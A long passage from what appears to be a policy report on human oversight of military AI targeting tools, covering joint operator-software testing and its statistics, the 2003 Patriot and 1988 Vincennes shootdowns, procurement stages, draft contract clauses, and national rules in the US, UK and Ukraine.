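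The evidence for these details is thinner than the evidence on automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air defence systems misidentified friendly aircraft and three people died. The causes included an error in an automated aid and the established practice of leaving the system in its automated settings. Defaults clearly mattered, but so did training and technical faults, so we cannot isolate the effect of a single button from these accidents.

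Pressure from superiors also affects an officer's review. Officers who told +972 about constant demands for more targets would have felt that pressure with any layout, but the supplier can at least avoid adding to it. A dashboard that ranks reviewers by approvals per hour counts every refusal against the officer, and a company that includes one because it looks impressive in a demonstration weakens the review it claims to support.

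If refusing is easy, officers will reject some real targets, as the cadets' frequent rejection of correct advice suggests. Overruling the software can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues point out that when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. How hard it is to overrule the software should therefore depend on the possible consequences. One officer should be able to refuse a nomination alone, but targeting an object that the model classifies as civilian should require a second officer who has reviewed the evidence separately.

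## Testing whether operators can oversee the system

A supplier has to test the software and the officers together to find out whether the officers will catch the software's mistakes. Giving them a wide image, a tested threshold and an easy way to refuse does not show that they will.

Measuring only the software's accuracy is cheaper, but it can mislead. With the target-nomination software at its looser threshold, officers who catch 80 per cent of the 95 wrong nominations a day let 19 through. If they catch only half, about 48 get through, although the software is equally accurate in both cases. If the supplier then installs a better model that makes only 60 wrong nominations a day, but the officers come to trust it and catch only half of them, 30 get through instead of 19. The supplier could truthfully advertise a more accurate product while its customer approved more attacks on civilian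 objects.

Joint Activity Testing measures this effect by comparing how people perform with a strong, a mediocre and a poor AI. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an AI Frontiers article by the method's developers, reports that AI help improved results in some situations and worsened them in others, and that experts often struggled to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them. The supplier of the target-nomination software could likewise run some sessions with a deliberately weakened model, to learn what officers would do if the real one performed badly on certain terrain.

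### Running a joint test

A basic test has six steps:

1. State the claim in advance, including the users, the conditions and the pass mark. For example: "Officers with the buyer's standard training, spending about ten minutes on each nomination, refuse at least 80 per cent of the wrong ones and at most 10 per cent of the right ones."
2. Plant errors that the testers can identify from other evidence. They should resemble the model's real mistakes, such as an excavator labelled as a tank.
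3. Recruit people who will do the job, and give them only the training they would normally get.
4. Reproduce the workload, time pressure and bad communications of real use. For the strike drone, that includes delayed video and a link that fails during the attack run.
5. Count the errors that operators catch and the correct nominations that they reject.
6. Repeat the test after any change that could affect how often the system is wrong or how people respond to it, such as a new model, a different threshold or a shorter training course.

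The test should contain planted errors about as often as errors occur in real work, because officers who expect an error in half the images will be more watchful than in a normal week. When errors are rare, the test has to be longer to include enough of them.

A test of oversight can mislead if the operators have too much or too little training. The company's own engineers know the model's weaknesses, so they would catch more errors than ordinary operators would. If soldiers have barely learned the system, they miss errors, and testers can't tell whether the soldiers or the product are at fault. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how testers sometimes hide poor preparation by scripting events to suit the crew. (MANPRINT was the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) Such scripting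 produces a "hollow test", which meets the requirement to hold a test but from which nobody learns anything. Hawley also warns against relying on questionnaires, because operators who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know".

Tests also commonly use unrealistic targets. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, says that the Pentagon often tests anti-drone prototypes against unrealistic stand-ins for enemy drones, which creates false confidence.

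A simulation can't fully reproduce the stress of combat. The supplier could get more realistic results by planting errors in an officer's daily work, but the software would then have to stop any test target the officer approved from reaching a strike unit.

### How many trials are enough

For rare and dangerous failures, such as an operator failing to stop an attack on a civilian vehicle, a supplier may want to show that the failure occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The supplier needs that chance to be 5 per cent or less:

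0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a hundred takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 if the plan allows one failure. With no failures, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the rate, so showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they are not if the same few people do them all. Suppose that one officer in ten consistently fails to notice a certain kind of error, and that six officers do 50 trials each. The chance that the six include no such officer is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. The supplier would therefore probably see no failures in 300 trials, even though a tenth of the product's users cannot oversee it.

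Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent trials the results are worth. If *N* is the total number of trials, *m* the number each person does and *r* the correlation between results from the same person, then:

effective number of trials = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between one officer's results is 0.1, six officers doing 50 trials each provide only about as much information as 51 independent trials. Sixty officers doing five each provide about as much as 214. At ten minutes a trial, each of the 60 would spend less than an hour on the test, so recruiting them is probably harder than paying for their time.

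Estimating a catch rate also takes more trials than a demonstration usually includes. If officers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 per cent. With about 250 planted errors, the range would narrow to 75 to 85 per cent if officers caught the same share.

These numbers apply only to the conditions of the test. Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that no method has clearly proved effective for testing systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. He added that differences between the test and the battlefield can produce unpredictable results (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A supplier should run the same scenario several times and report which conditions it left out.

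### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air and missile defence system made by Raytheon. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Raytheon has described it as having "automated operations" with a human override. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

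Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile heading for them. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, received no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, but the inquiry's figure is probably better because it investigated this accident in detail.

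Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. By the time of that shootdown, the Army had already introduced safety measures intended to put people firmly in control, according to Breaking Defense.

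Accounts differ on how much control people had over the Patriot batteries. Breaking Defense says that the batteries were in automatic mode when the Tornado was hit and would fire unless someone overrode them, but according to the British inquiry, the crew launched the missile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, says that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft.

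### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. But two of the 11 American Patriot engagements that Hawley counts shot down friendly aircraft. The error rate looks far lower when those two shootdowns are compared with the roughly 41,000 sorties that friendly aircraft flew in the same 30 days, about one for every 20,000.

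The inquiries found faults in almost every part of the system:

| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Automation | The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and the Tornado's descent matched them |
| Displays | The Defense Science Board found the displays and software a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and did not practise spotting false alarms |
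| Identification | The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew, and the Patriot battery had not loaded a second set of codes |
| Communications | The battery's main equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture |

Some of these faults went back many years. Breaking Defense, citing Hawley, reports that much of the software came from Safeguard, an earlier programme for intercepting nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had become worse at tracking aircraft because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited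 training.

Tests had revealed the danger well before the war. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that in trials with real aircraft and crews, the Patriot would have shot down friendly planes if the missiles had been live. A 1996 Pentagon report noted "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests earlier that decade. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for the system's known errors in classifying aircraft, but this was "never verified empirically".

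A joint test of the software and its crews could have checked this without waiting for errors to happen by chance. Showing directly that the Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000 would take about 60,000 trials. Testers can instead run the software on large amounts of recorded radar data to measure how often it misclassifies aircraft, then show crews several hundred misclassified aircraft to measure how often they fire. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of the rate of wrongful shootdowns, provided that the errors shown to crews resemble real ones.

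The Army tested a software upgrade with crews in 2006. Hawley's team found that the unit's training was inadequate and that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent. The team came under "enormous pressure" to support releasing the upgrade on the promise of later fixes. Army rules required managers to produce a plan for correcting equipment faults, but the evaluators had no power to demand a similar plan for training. A supplier or buyer that plans a joint test should decide beforehand who must act if the operators fail.

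### Raytheon, the Army and a lawsuit

Hawley writes that the prime contractor and the Army's development offices, testers and human-factors specialists, including his own community, all overlooked or played down the problems. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problems to a development process that left user feedback until the end, when Raytheon and the Army could no longer easily change the design.

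White's widow sued Raytheon, alleging that the company knew the Patriot frequently misidentified friendly aircraft. Raytheon replied that the Army had set acceptable limits for the system's ability to identify targets, knew of its weaknesses and deployed it anyway. It also blamed the way the operation was run. The crew had apparently not checked the target fully or ordered the missile to destroy itself, and the Army had not connected the Patriot to the surveillance aircraft that was correctly tracking White as friendly.

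In *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2008), Judge Richard Stearns accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information. But he dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing state secrets, including the specifications it needed for the contractor defence. No court decided how to divide responsibility between Raytheon and the Army. If Raytheon's account of what the Army knew is accurate, the Army bears much of the responsibility for deploying the system without better training. That would not excuse a designer that relied on crews to catch errors without checking that they could.

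### Aegis and the opposite approach

The US Navy's Aegis air defence system has similar levels of automation to the Army's Patriot, but CSET finds that the Navy used it very differently. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode and taught crews to trust it. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might fail.

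The Navy's approach did not prevent the *Vincennes* from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, although Aegis's altitude readings showed it climbing. Ding attributes part of the error to the display, which did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to work this out themselves by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued in the 1970s for adding an indicator of whether altitude was rising or falling. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

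The crew may also have asked about the wrong aircraft. According to one reconstruction, Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy plane landing far away. A test with several aircraft and a busy crew might have exposed this problem. But government auditors found that in Aegis sea trials, threats came from a predictable area and other events warned the crews that an attack was about to begin.

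The official report on the shootdown runs to 153 pages and refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times, but never mentions RCA. Stress, inexperience and the fighting nearby also contributed, so a better display might not have prevented the attack. Still, the two cases together are good evidence that operators and the machine need to be tested together, whether the operators trust the machine or are trained to question it.

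### Who should run the test

The supplier has to test first, because only the supplier can change the design cheaply. According to a study of military aviation accidents cited by Ding, the earliest design stage accounts for 70 to 90 per cent of decisions relevant to safety. A test with a dozen officers and a mock-up of the screen could reveal that the image crop is too tight before anyone builds the product. But the supplier wants to sell the product, and can easily choose test errors that users are likely to catch.

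The buyer has the crews who will operate the system and knows where they will use it. It can also set the standard in advance. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) argues that buyers should publish the error rates they will accept and the testing they require. However, the Patriot upgrade shows that a buyer in a hurry can be as reluctant as a supplier to hear about problems.

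An independent tester has less reason to want the product to pass than the company that built it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certification before the government awards a contract, so that the armed forces and Congress can see where a system is likely to fail. Independent testers need access to secret data and serving crews, which only the buyer can provide.

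The UK's AI Model Arena, a Ministry of Defence scheme for evaluating suppliers' models, could help with the first part of this work. But comparing models cannot show how officers will respond to the models' mistakes. The ministry could test the two best models with the same group of officers. The slightly less accurate model might be safer if its errors were easier to notice.

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees weapons testing independently of the offices that buy the weapons. Coyle held that post when tests exposed the Patriot's errors, and the Army still went to war without fixing them, so independent oversight is of limited use without the power to delay a system. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office by about half, to 46 staff, and called some of its functions redundant. A smaller office will probably examine fewer systems or examine them less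 closely, while the Pentagon is trying to buy AI faster.

One sensible arrangement is for the supplier to test early versions, the buyer to provide crews for the final test, and an independent body to choose the planted errors and keep the answers secret until the end. That body should also report failures to someone who does not manage the purchase.

### Giving the results to the lawyers

Lawyers reviewing a weapon need separate results for each set of circumstances in which the buyer might use it. Suppose operators of the strike drone stop 95 per cent of attacks on planted civilian vehicles in open country, but only 60 per cent in towns with a three-second video delay. An average of the two would be of little use to a lawyer, but the separate figures could support approval for open country and a ban on use in towns until the supplier fixes the problem.

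The law sets no minimum catch rate, so lawyers should help to choose the scenarios before the test begins. Vincent Boulanin told the Lords committee of fears that autonomous weapons might not recognise people whom the law protects because they are out of the fight. The drone's testers could include a truck whose crew has climbed out and is surrendering, and see whether the operator notices in time.

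The test results for the target-nomination software are relevant to the duty to take precautions even if the software never gets a legal review. A commander who knows that officers miss half of the wrong nominations after six hours has a strong reason to shorten their shifts or require a second check.

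## Writing oversight into procurement and contracts

A buyer may learn from testing that its officers miss half of the software's wrong target nominations, but it can demand a better product only if the contract gives it that right. Otherwise it may have to pay for the software as delivered and then pay again for the changes. The two sides therefore need to settle most questions about human oversight before they sign.

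Goussac and Boulanin divide military procurement into six phases: assessing the operational need, specifying technical requirements, looking for suppliers and inviting bids, evaluating bids and choosing one, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. This sequence suits hardware that takes decades to develop, such as the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and began to receive in 2011. When militaries buy AI, the phases often overlap or repeat, because a supplier may have a new model ready before the buyer has finished evaluating the old one.

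### From the first need to the final review

The buyer should first ask whether it needs AI at all. Goussac and Boulanin want it to consider whether another method would achieve the same aim, and whether its forces can realistically use the product within their legal obligations, policies and resources. Suppose an army wants the target-nomination software because its analysts find only 60 possible targets a day, while its four reviewers could check 192. More nominations might then be useful. If the analysts already find 250, the software would only add to the backlog of unchecked targets, and the army should hire more reviewers instead. The supplier knows how much review its product needs and should tell the buyer, even if this loses the sale. These early conversations are valuable, but Goussac and Boulanin warn that companies can use them to shape the military's requirements.

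In the next phase, the buyer turns the need into requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable". The requirement that "a human must remain in the loop" is none of these, since an officer with four seconds to approve a target would satisfy it. A requirement that officers catch a minimum share of planted errors is much better, and it still applies if the supplier changes the model. An American supplier that wants to keep the contractor defence should also ask officials to approve the details of the screen. The supplier should object to any requirement that is impossible to meet at this stage, rather than after winning the contract.

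When the buyer invites bids, it should tell every company what evidence it expects. The UK's Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026 with templates that buyers could use for this. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes the handbook's "model cards", which cover a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and its "system cards", which cover the whole system and its setting. The system card is probably more useful for oversight, because a model card for a recognition model would not show how tightly the officer's screen crops an image.

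The buyer then has to check what the bidders claim. A bidder might advertise a model as 95 per cent accurate. If 1,900 of every 2,000 objects in the area are civilian, a program that labelled everything civilian would also be 95 per cent accurate and would never find a target. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states need their own experts, or outside evaluators they trust, to test such claims. A supplier can help by reporting detection rates and false alarms separately and by letting the buyer try the product on images the buyer supplies.

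At delivery, the buyer's officers should test the exact version they will use. Goussac and Boulanin also want clear lines of responsibility for procurement decisions, and a clear way for information from technical evaluators to reach the people who decide. If an official accepts the strike drone despite poor results in towns, they should sign for the decision by name and make sure commanders receive the restriction. The supplier should confirm in writing which version it delivered and which known faults remain.

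The final review compares the result with the original need. If officers are handling 300 nominations a day instead of 192, they have less time for each than they had in the acceptance test, so the test results no longer apply. The buyer should then test again or reduce the volume. The supplier should contribute its record of faults and complaints, which both sides will need when they write the next contract.

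### Five clauses in plain words

Lawyers writing these duties into a contract have few military templates to copy. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) explains that the UK Ministry of Defence's standard conditions on intellectual property and technical data were written for patents, designs and technical documents, not for training data or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), parts of the ministry reported a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms". Civilian templates provide some of the missing terms. For example, SCL's *AI Clauses Project* (2023) has a clause on the supplier's permission to use its training data.

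The drafts below are for the target-nomination software. A lawyer would need to adapt them, but an officer or an engineer should be able to understand them without one. The first deals with disclosure:

> The supplier gives the buyer all its test results for the product, including failures, for each type of object, terrain and light. It lists the conditions it has not tested and names the companies that supplied the models and other main components. It updates all of this with each new version.

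Suppliers will object that a clause requiring them to disclose test results and known weaknesses exposes trade secrets. This is reasonable for training data and model weights, which a competitor could use, but weaker for error rates, which would mainly embarrass the supplier. An enemy could exploit a list of weaknesses, so the buyer may have to classify it. The clause can also penalise careful companies, since a supplier that tests more finds more failures to report. The buyer can reduce this problem by requiring the same minimum tests from every bidder. If a supplier uses another company's language model and that company refuses to share its test results, the supplier should tell the buyer that it cannot fully assess that component.

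The buyer also needs a right to test the product for itself:

> The buyer, or an independent tester it chooses, may test any version with the buyer's own images and officers. The supplier provides a working copy within ten days and lets the tester read the logs. The buyer may show the results to its lawyers and auditors.

Defence Online (2025) similarly recommends access to data logs and audits that the buyer can trigger regularly. Testing costs money and takes engineers away from other work, which burdens a start-up more than an established arms maker. The parties could agree that the buyer pays for each test unless the product fails. The supplier should be able to reject a tester that works for a competitor, but not one merely known for being strict.

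For the human role, Defence Online advises the parties to agree in the contract that an operator can override the system. A stop button that works two seconds too late might satisfy such a term. It is safer to make successful oversight a condition of acceptance:

> The buyer accepts the software only after its own officers, working at the planned pace, have rejected at least 80 per cent of 250 planted errors and no more than 10 per cent of the correct nominations. The software sends nothing to a strike unit until an officer has opened the full image and approved the target.

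The supplier's payment would then depend on officers it does not choose or train. If they are tired or badly prepared, a good product could fail, so the contract should also specify their training, their hours and the number of nominations they review.

Chance also affects the test result. If officers using the product have a true catch rate of 80 per cent, they will catch fewer than 200 of 250 errors in nearly half of all tests. To have a 95 per cent chance of reaching the pass mark, they need a true catch rate of about 84 per cent, even if every trial is independent. A supplier should design for the higher rate. The buyer should limit the number of retests, because a product that is not quite good enough will eventually pass if the supplier can keep trying.

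Passing the test is of little value if the supplier can change the product the following week. Some companies sell AI as a service, with continuous updates, usually through the cloud, so the contract needs a rule on changes:

> The supplier obtains the buyer's written consent before changing anything that affects the nominations or the officer's screen. The supplier repeats the agreed software tests after a routine update. The buyer repeats the test with officers after a change to the screen, the types of target or the region of use. The buyer informs the supplier before connecting the software to another system.

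Full requalification after every update would cause delays, and the army may need a new model within days if the enemy finds a way to disguise its vehicles. CSIS cites a finding by the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates too often for full requalification each time. It proposes a faster route for routine changes, including retraining on fresh data if the product's use stays the same. This is sensible for the software tests but slightly too lenient for oversight, because a retrained model may make new mistakes that officers find harder to notice. A short trial with a few officers would reveal a large drop in their performance without delaying the update for long.

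The duty to inform the supplier about new connections responds to a problem that Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* (2026) illustrates with an invented product, Raven Assist. A British defence organisation buys it urgently to sort sensor data, and the supplier's terms forbid using it to select or guide lethal force. A contractor then feeds Raven Assist's output into another system, and it becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer points out that a human made the decision. The supplier replies that its restriction was meant to keep the tool further from such decisions. Hogan Lovells recommend permissions, logs and other technical controls as well as contract terms. They add that procurement law often limits changes to a public contract after its award, so the parties should allow for likely growth at the start.

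The last clause sets out what happens when something goes wrong:

> If the software fails the acceptance test, the supplier corrects it at its own expense, and the buyer withholds payment until it passes. If a serious fault appears later, the buyer may return at once to the last accepted version. If the supplier has hidden a test result, the buyer may end the contract and recover its money. The supplier supports the last accepted version for a year while the buyer finds a replacement.

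Strong remedies raise the price, and unlimited liability could keep small companies out of the market. Severe penalties for every fault would also give suppliers a reason not to report faults, so the draft reserves the harshest penalty for concealment. CSIS suggests that a neutral third party hold copies of the training data and model weights in case a supplier goes bankrupt or refuses to cooperate. A start-up whose whole value lies in its model will find this hard to accept, and the contract should state exactly when the buyer may obtain the copies.

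None of these clauses helps the family of someone killed in a mistaken strike, because a contract normally gives rights only to the parties that sign it. The buyer could at least require the supplier to preserve its records and cooperate with any official investigation into civilian harm.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine

Governments differ in how much of this they require. In all three countries below, the main rules bind officials or the state, and affect suppliers mostly through what officials ask for.

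| Country | What is binding | What is not publicly clear |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 on officials who develop and buy weapons; whatever they put in a contract | How the Pentagon applies its ethical principles on short schedules |
| United Kingdom | The compulsory parts of JSP 936 on ministry staff | What evidence a three-month purchase includes |
| Ukraine | International law on the state; reportedly, a review before Brave1 funds or markets a product | Who carries out the review and what it tests |

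In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in June 2022. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the pathway called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies for products that the armed forces cannot use in line with the principles. That is close to what a supplier's contract needs, but the language binds a company only once an official puts it in the company's contract. Directive 3000.09 gives the principles and the pathway more force for weapons by requiring that weapons be designed and used consistently with both. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may have changed that requirement.

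The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, launched in August 2023, put officials applying these policies under time pressure. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. It invited proposals through a "commercial solutions opening", whose agreements bypass the usual, lengthy federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon said that its policies on ethical AI still applied. But when Goussac and Boulanin published their report in February 2026, six months after the longer deadline, it was still unclear from public documents how officials could apply that guidance on such a schedule.

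The pressure increased in January 2026, when Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and, in the same memorandum, demanded "any lawful use" terms. Those terms don't prevent officials from requiring test results or refusing a product that fails its acceptance test. An American supplier that cannot restrict how the buyer uses its software can still offer the disclosure and testing clauses, which give the buyer more power.

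British rules are more detailed. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to the ministry's staff throughout a system's life. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Teams must explain where people are involved in each agreed use of a system and who is accountable for it. They must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence, and after an update they must test both old and new behaviour. But the passage on contract terms, which covers access to data and algorithms, uses only "should". The cover note describes the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the added risk.

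Under JSP 936, the most serious ethical risks go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers, while moderate and minor ones stay within the organisation concerned. Teams choose the level of approval based on the risk that would remain if the safeguards worked as intended. The officer is the main safeguard for the target-nomination software. A team that assumes officers will catch nearly every mistake could rate the remaining risk as moderate and never send the decision to anyone more senior. If tests show that officers miss half the mistakes, the rating should rise. Suppliers should therefore make sure the people who rate the risk have seen the results of the joint test.

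Seventeen defence organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the nuclear weapons maker AWE, each have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the Ministry of Defence, these officers make sure that their organisation has suitable policies, training and ways to escalate problems, and they submit yearly statements backed by auditable evidence. They do not test or certify systems, so a supplier cannot treat a good relationship with one of them as approval of its product. Companies don't have to appoint an equivalent, though Whittaker expects many to have someone in a similar role.

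British procurement has also become much faster. The Integrated Procurement Model of 2024 set limits of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. It made "spiral development" the default, in which the ministry fields a basic version quickly and then improves it. Goussac and Boulanin note that the model does not explain how the commitment to responsible AI fits in. In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for software, AI and off-the-shelf products. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award, although that figure also covers ships and other complex equipment. CSIS finds that the ministry has not yet turned its rules on monitoring and updates into concrete contract terms.

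Some of the British guidance is also hard for outsiders to obtain. When Sari and Evans wrote in June 2026, the ministry had not yet published the handbook's section on legal governance. *Supporting Resources*, an undated page for users of a set of AI ethics cards, says the ministry's toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not available to the public and advises readers to ask their ministry contact for access. A company with no such contact may have to guess how officials will rate its product.

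Ukraine buys under far greater pressure than either country. It set up Brave1 in April 2023 to connect the armed forces with companies and investors and to speed up research and testing. Military units can buy directly from its online marketplace, which lists more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and surveillance systems. A unit at the front knows which drones the enemy jammed last week and can report a fault to the maker without waiting for a ministry. But it probably has no lawyer or statistician to examine the maker's claims, so the check before a product is listed is especially important.

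Companies reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 will fund or market their technology. The review is supposed to show that the technology complies with Ukrainian law, international humanitarian law and NATO-compatible standards. Goussac and Boulanin found few public details of how it works, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers test how well operators catch mistakes, or whether an updated product has to pass again. Ukraine's digital ministry said in 2024 that it did not intend to propose rules for AI in defence, because it wanted rapid innovation without regulatory constraints. But as a party to Additional Protocol I, Ukraine must still review new weapons, however its units buy them.

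### Products that exist before anyone asks for them

A requirement can shape a design only if the buyer writes it before the company finishes the design. The design of a privately funded product is usually finished by the time the ministry sees it. Sari and Evans give the example of Helsing, founded in 2021, which used venture capital to develop the HX-2 strike drone and a decision-support platform called Altra. British forces are now testing its drones and software.

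Late changes to such a product are expensive. If the maker built the strike drone around a camera that identifies vehicles at 150 metres, giving the operator time to stop the final attack run may require a better camera, a retrained model and new flight tests. A small order will not cover the cost of these changes, and a buyer that urgently needs drones may accept the camera as it is.

JSP 936 requires teams to apply it from the outset of development "where MOD requirements lead to the use of AI", which implies that the ministry's requirement comes first. A company that decided on its own to use AI had no ministry requirement to follow. If the ministry later buys the product, it must reach the same level of confidence in it as in AI developed in-house, but it may have to produce any missing evidence itself.

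Sari and Evans advise the ministry to first separate legal questions from ethical ones, because JSP 936 has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law. The ministry should then work out what the law of armed conflict requires for particular uses of AI, including decision support, and turn this into performance requirements. It should tell industry about these early, through a central team that can give companies practical advice. Sari and Evans suggest giving this role to the lawyers who already review new weapons, in what was until recently called Defence Futures. Those lawyers have too few staff for the extra work and no mandate to deal with start-ups that are new to defence, which need the most help.

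This is good advice, and following it would cost much less than redesigning finished products. A start-up could show the published requirements to its investors to justify the cost of a better camera. The ministry would have to settle some legal questions on which experts disagree, and its answers might not satisfy buyers in other countries. The ministry also can't force a company to follow guidance before there is a contract. But a company that hopes to sell to the UK would at least know what the ministry will test, and could no longer claim that it hadn't been told.

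### Whether speed and care conflict

The argument for faster procurement is serious. Ukraine's experience suggests that an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts, so a drone that spends a year in testing may be obsolete when it arrives, and soldiers can die waiting for it. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Both companies profit from faster sales, but they are right about how quickly software changes.

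Goussac and Boulanin argue that reforms meant to speed up procurement can also improve oversight. Closer contact with suppliers gives the buyer a chance to question whether it needs the product, and repeated small deliveries create several points at which a named person must decide whether to continue. Demand for assurance can also justify spending on independent testing. They add that this will happen only if states organise procurement for that purpose. The argument is plausible but largely untested. Their three national examples do not yet demonstrate success, because none of the governments has published enough to show that faster purchases were checked as carefully as slower ones.

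At the looser threshold in the draft contract's test, about half of the nominations are wrong, so a realistic test with 250 planted errors needs roughly 490 nominations. At ten minutes each, these take about 80 hours of officers' time, or less than an hour and a half for each of 60 officers. At the stricter threshold, only a fifth of the nominations are wrong, so the test needs more of them and takes about 200 hours. Either test would fit into a three-month purchase if the buyer had already prepared the images and found the officers.

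Speed and care conflict more sharply when the product fails, because someone then has to delay it while soldiers are waiting. The evaluators of the Patriot upgrade faced that pressure in 2006. Proving that a dangerous failure is very rare also takes far longer, because it can require thousands of trials. The British ministry has too few qualified staff, a shortage that its Responsible AI Senior Officers all identified as their most significant challenge. A faster purchasing route will give the qualified staff more products to check, so products will have to wait or be checked less thoroughly. Hiring more qualified staff would help with both speed and care.

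Buying in stages can also reduce the conflict. The buyer could first accept the strike drone only for open country and only in the mode that waits for approval, then allow its use in towns after further tests. Troops would get a useful weapon early, and the supplier would learn from real operations. But the basic version might leave out features that make oversight possible, such as a reliable stop command, because the supplier has promised them for later. The buyer should refuse any version without them. If a country under attack decides it cannot wait even for a short test, its officials should record which checks they skipped, limit the product's use accordingly and set a date for completing those checks.

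## Supporting the system after delivery

The product a buyer accepts may differ from the one its officers are using six months later. By then the supplier may have retrained the recognition model, reworded the explanations and advised the buyer on settings. Armed forces have relied on companies for maintenance and training for centuries, as Bruun and Bo point out in their October 2026 SIPRI analysis. But a software engineer, unlike a mechanic replacing a truck's gearbox, can unintentionally affect which targets an officer approves.

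### Sorting updates by their effect on people

Suppose the supplier of the target-nomination software retrains its model without changing the screen or the threshold. With the old model at the looser threshold, four officers received 185 nominations a day and had about ten minutes for each. The new model scores everything slightly higher, so at the same threshold it detects 95 of the 100 military objects and raises false alarms on 8 per cent of the 1,900 civilian ones. The officers now receive 247 nominations a day, of which 152 are wrong, and have less than eight minutes for each. The buyer chose the threshold for the results it gave with the old model, and the update has changed those results.

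The supplier should classify an update by its effect on the operator's work, regardless of how much code is new, and use that classification to decide which tests to run. The contract specifies who must consent to a change.

| Effect on the operator | Example | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Faster encryption of stored files | The software alone |
| Different cases or workload | A retrained model or a new ranking rule | The software, the number of nominations and a few officers |
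| Different information | A tighter crop or reworded explanations | The full test with officers |
| Different powers or time to act | A new attack mode or a shorter time to approve | The full test, after new training and advice from the buyer's lawyers |

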